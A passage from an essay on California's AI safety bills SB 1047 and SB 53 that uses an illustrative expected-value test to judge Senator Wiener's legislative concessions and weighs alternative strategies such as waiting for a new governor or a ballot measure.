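Unlike the trade groups, Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. He doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more, but told Transformer that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". For someone with Ball's views, removing liability improved the bill and also made it easier to sign.

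### A break-even test

Some of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a bill is worth 1 if the governor signs it and nothing if it fails, and that its chance of signature is *p*. Its expected value is then *p*. Dropping a provision that carries a share *d* of the bill's value leaves a bill worth 1 − *d*, and raises the chance of signature to *q*. The weaker bill has an expected value of *q*(1 − *d*), so the concession pays only if

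*q* / *p* > 1 / (1 − *d*).

Suppose a provision accounts for 30 percent of a bill's value, and the bill has a 50 percent chance of being signed with it included. Removing the provision is worthwhile only if that multiplies the chance of signature by more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which would raise it above about 71 percent. If the chance would rise only to 65 percent, the bill's author does better to keep the provision and accept the greater risk of a veto.

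All the numbers in this test, including these, are illustrative. Nobody has measured what share of SB 1047's value came from liability, and people who disagree about AI risk would estimate it very differently. A provision that does more harm than good has a negative *d*, so dropping it is worthwhile even if the chance of signature stays the same. Anthropic thought uniform price lists would do more harm than good, and Ball presumably thought the same of liability.

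Failure may also be worth something. If a vetoed bill leaves room for a better one later, and signing a weak law would close that room, the author gives up this prospect by conceding. Call its value *f*, again as a share of the full bill. The requirement becomes

*q* / *p* > (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d* − *f*).

*f* should include only what would be lost if the bill were signed. A later bill doesn't affect the comparison if it would be just as likely, and add just as much, after a signature as after a veto. A signed law can also make later laws easier to pass. The table shows how much each assumption changes the answer for a provision worth 30 percent, starting from a 50 percent chance.

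| Illustrative assumption | Chance of signature needed after the concession |
|---|---|
| Failure is worth nothing | About 71 percent |
| Failure leaves a prospect worth 20 percent of the full bill | 80 percent |
| Failure leaves a prospect worth 40 percent | 100 percent |
| Any signed law adds 20 percent by making later laws easier | About 67 percent |
| The weaker law costs 20 percent by absorbing demand for a strong one | 100 percent |

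In the two rows that show 100 percent, the concession would at best break even, and only if the governor was certain to sign. Whether it was worth making therefore depends about as much on Rosenberg's worry and Anthropic's hope about later laws as on the provision itself.

Whether a concession is worthwhile also depends on the bill's initial chance of becoming law. If that chance is only 10 percent, giving up half the bill's value is worthwhile once doing so raises the chance above 20 percent. If the chance is already 80 percent, giving up more than a fifth of the bill's value can't be worthwhile, even if it makes enactment certain. Legislators should therefore make large concessions when a bill is nearly hopeless and concede less as its prospects improve.

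But legislators seldom face just one choice about concessions. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped California legislators draft AI bills, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that weakening sometimes comes "in many rounds". Two rounds that each remove 30 percent of a bill's remaining value leave it with 49 percent of the original. If the original bill had a 50 percent chance of being signed, the two rounds together would lower its expected value even if they guaranteed a signature, although either might have looked worthwhile alone.

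The value of a provision also depends on which others remain in the bill. Outside audits and whistleblower protections for contractors are both ways to discover that a company skipped its tests. Losing one is tolerable while the other remains, so removing the second does more harm than removing it alone would have. Wiener dropped the audits first and the contractor protections a few days later.

### The test in 2024

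SB 1047 faced strong opposition by August 2024. If the bill had a 30 percent chance of being signed without the amendments, and the amendments removed a fifth of its value, they only had to raise that chance above 37.5 percent to be worth making. Mowshowitz thought the August compromises weakened the bill "somewhat" and that many of the other changes improved it, so he could reasonably have judged the amendments worthwhile.

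Critics who said the amendments had effectively erased enforcement would have put the loss much higher. If the amendments removed 60 percent of the bill's value, its chance of becoming law had to rise from 30 percent to above 75 percent for the bargain to be worthwhile. That was never likely while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress remained opposed. The dispute over the August bargain was therefore largely about how much the power to fine developers before harm occurred was worth. The loss was probably nearer the lower estimate, because the final text kept audits, the duty of reasonable care and court orders for any violation.

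The veto of SB 1047 does not prove that conceding was a mistake, since a sound decision can still turn out badly. A better criticism is that the amendments addressed none of the objections in the veto message, so they may have raised the chance of a signature by only a few percentage points. Even on the lower estimate of how much they weakened the bill, that would not have been enough to justify them.

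The bill's failure also had some value, because Newsom set up the Working Group whose report led to SB 53. If supporters had expected this and valued the prospect at 30 percent of the full bill's value, the required chance in the mild case would have risen from 37.5 to 42 percent. Few of them did expect it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Because the bill failed, the August concessions took no legal protection away from the public. Their only lasting drawback would be a lower starting point for the next bill, and in 2025 Wiener chose to start lower still.

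### The test in 2025

The test gives different answers for different cuts in SB 53. The largest cut was liability, which Wiener left out when a bill like SB 1047 had poor prospects, with the same governor in office and the same companies opposed. If such a bill had a 10 percent chance of becoming law and liability was half its value, dropping liability only had to raise the chance above 20 percent to be worthwhile. In early September, Ball put SB 53's chance at about 75 percent. Even if he was far too optimistic, dropping liability was probably worth it.

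By late August the bill was much more likely to become law, so further cuts had to raise its chance by more to be worth making. Suppose its chance was then 60 percent. A round that removed a fifth of its remaining value had to lift the chance above 75 percent, and a round that removed two-fifths could not have been worth making. Ball gave his estimate while Wiener was still amending the bill, so it is unclear which text he meant. If he meant the text before the last round, that round was worth making only if it removed less than a quarter of the bill's value.

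Besides the governor, SB 53 had to get past the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills go to the floor. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was negotiating with tech opponents before a committee vote that could end his effort for a second year. According to San Francisco Public Press, the committee passed the bill on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it. The amendment probably removed the audits, which were gone from the text printed on 2 September. If the committee would otherwise have blocked the bill, Wiener had no real choice but to accept the change.

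The second round, on 5 September, is harder to assess. Wiener's spokesman told the same newspaper that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. If Newsom's staff had said he would veto the bill without them, its chance of becoming law before that round was close to zero, and almost any cut would pass the test. If the changes were mainly meant to satisfy the trade groups, they achieved little, because those groups still opposed the bill. Wiener supported the first explanation in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, where he said that the governor had "laid out a path, and we followed that path". But he said this while he still needed Newsom's signature, and the path in the Working Group's report had included outside checks and protection for contractors.

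The audits would not have started until 2030, so anyone who expected California to rewrite the law before then had little to lose by giving them up. But the late start also meant that the audits would not have burdened developers in the short run, so it would be surprising if they had to be removed. On the public evidence, the concessions on audits and contractors are the hardest to justify. Neither Wiener's critics nor his supporters can show whether the bill would have survived without these concessions.

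### What Wiener could have done instead

Wiener could have refused further cuts in September 2025 and sent Newsom the July text. To veto it, Newsom would have had to reject a bill based on his own report, and Transformer noted that his wife publicly supported AI regulation. The sponsors of New York's AI bill did roughly the same thing. The San Francisco Public Press reports that when Governor Hochul sent them a draft taken nearly verbatim from SB 53, they held out for more, and they kept some terms stricter than California's. But Hochul could negotiate changes after the legislature had passed the bill, while Newsom could only accept or reject the text he received, so the tactic was riskier in California.

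Another option was to wait for the next governor, since Newsom could not seek a third term. The argument for waiting was that he had unusual reasons to please the industry. In *Newsom had big plans to regulate AI. Trump said* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025), Jim Ross, who ran Newsom's first campaign for mayor of San Francisco, said that Newsom was running for president and needed money from AI donors. A successor without presidential ambitions might sign more AI regulation.

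But nobody in 2025 could know who the next governor would be. KPBS's *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins California governor’s race, defeating Republican Steve Hilton* (2026) reports that Becerra was not among the top contenders for the first months of his campaign, and rose only after a front-runner left the race. A bill signed in his first autumn as governor would probably have taken effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53, and California would have had no frontier AI law in the meantime. If Wiener's campaign for Congress succeeded, he would not have been in the Senate to carry the bill. Signing SB 53 also did not stop anyone from trying again for a stronger law under Becerra. Waiting would have been the better plan only if the weak law made a strong one much less likely, and by late 2026 it had not visibly done so.

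A ballot measure would have bypassed the governor. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors, child-safety advocates planned to revive its protections through a statewide initiative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don’t flee* (2025). Polling on AI safety also looked encouraging. Wiener claimed support for SB 1047 was "pushing 80%", higher than the 62 percent in the jointly worded poll, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, found that 70 percent of Californians favoured strong AI laws.

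Such support may not last through a campaign. Frazier compared polls on AI with asking people whether quasars will end the world, and Wiener admitted that AI did not matter to voters as much as housing or health care. Companies had already put millions of dollars into political funds to fight regulation and could have spent that money against a ballot measure. The Legislature also cannot change a law that voters have approved unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change. A mistake in the text could therefore be very hard to correct, which matters more when the technology changes this fast.

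Lastly, Wiener could have relied on labour and public support and stopped trying to satisfy developers. He did build such a coalition to some extent. The California Assembly analysis of September 2025 describes SB 53's supporters, apart from Anthropic, as a large group of civil society, labour and AI safety organisations. KQED reported that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom, comparing the bill with rules they wished had existed when social media began. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* called the coalition broader than the one behind SB 1047.

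But SB 1047 also had unions, actors and favourable polls on its side, and Newsom vetoed it. AB 1064 is a closer comparison, because it reached him in the same session as SB 53. It concerned chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, a danger far easier to explain to voters than catastrophic risk. The industry fought it hard, and the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, said lobbyists had put tremendous pressure on the governor. Newsom vetoed it, saying it might keep minors from using AI tools at all. He may have been sincere, but the veto suggests that public sympathy alone would not have been enough to get a stronger SB 53 signed over determined opposition from developers.
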